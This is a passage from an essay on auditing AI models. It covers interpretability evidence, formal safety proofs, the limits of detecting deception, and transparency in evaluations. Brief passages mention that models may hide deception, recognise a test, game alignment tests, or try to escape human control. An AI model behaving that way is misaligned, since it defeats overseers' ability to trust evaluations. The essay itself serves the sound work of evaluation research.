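Some of the examples in Sengupta and colleagues' proposal require too little evidence. One is that auditors could check whether bias-detection circuits activate properly across demographic groups. But a circuit can activate without changing any decision, so the auditor would also have to switch it off and compare the outcomes. The proposal is also mainly about models that companies have yet to build. For current models, Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the work takes a lot of computation and expertise, and that patching does not yet scale to the largest ones. They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive stories that fail under scrutiny and could give an audit false authority.

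Advocates of formal guarantees want stronger evidence than any sample can provide. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed that developers prove that a system meets a written safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. Interpretability might help with such proofs. The same year, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that understanding the mechanism made the proofs shorter. Such a proof covers every input in its scope, so it doesn't depend on sampling. But someone still has to define mathematically what counts as biased advice or a dangerous answer, and the proof could be valid even if that definition were wrong.

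Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, was more sceptical, arguing in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deception in advanced models. The tools capture only part of what a model represents, so a researcher who finds no deception can't tell whether there was any. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In December 2025 the team said it would take a "pragmatic" approach, putting less effort into fully reverse-engineering networks and more into concrete safety problems where it could measure progress, and trying simple methods first.

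These positions conflict less over audits than they seem to. Nanda's objection applies to claims of absence, for which an auditor can offer limited assurance at best, but it does not weaken counterexamples. An auditor who recovers "deleted" knowledge has refuted the claim of deletion, even if the tools miss most of what the model contains. The pragmatic approach also suggests a sensible way to spend an audit's budget, which is to use well-chosen prompts when they can settle the question and keep interventions for claims about mechanisms or for models that may recognise a test.

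Another objection is that auditing has come too early. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to game them. Anthropic likewise says that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

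The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026 solve only part of this problem, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. If auditors publish their prompts, failed controls and reasons for each choice, other researchers can find mistakes in the method, which they could not do from a verdict alone.
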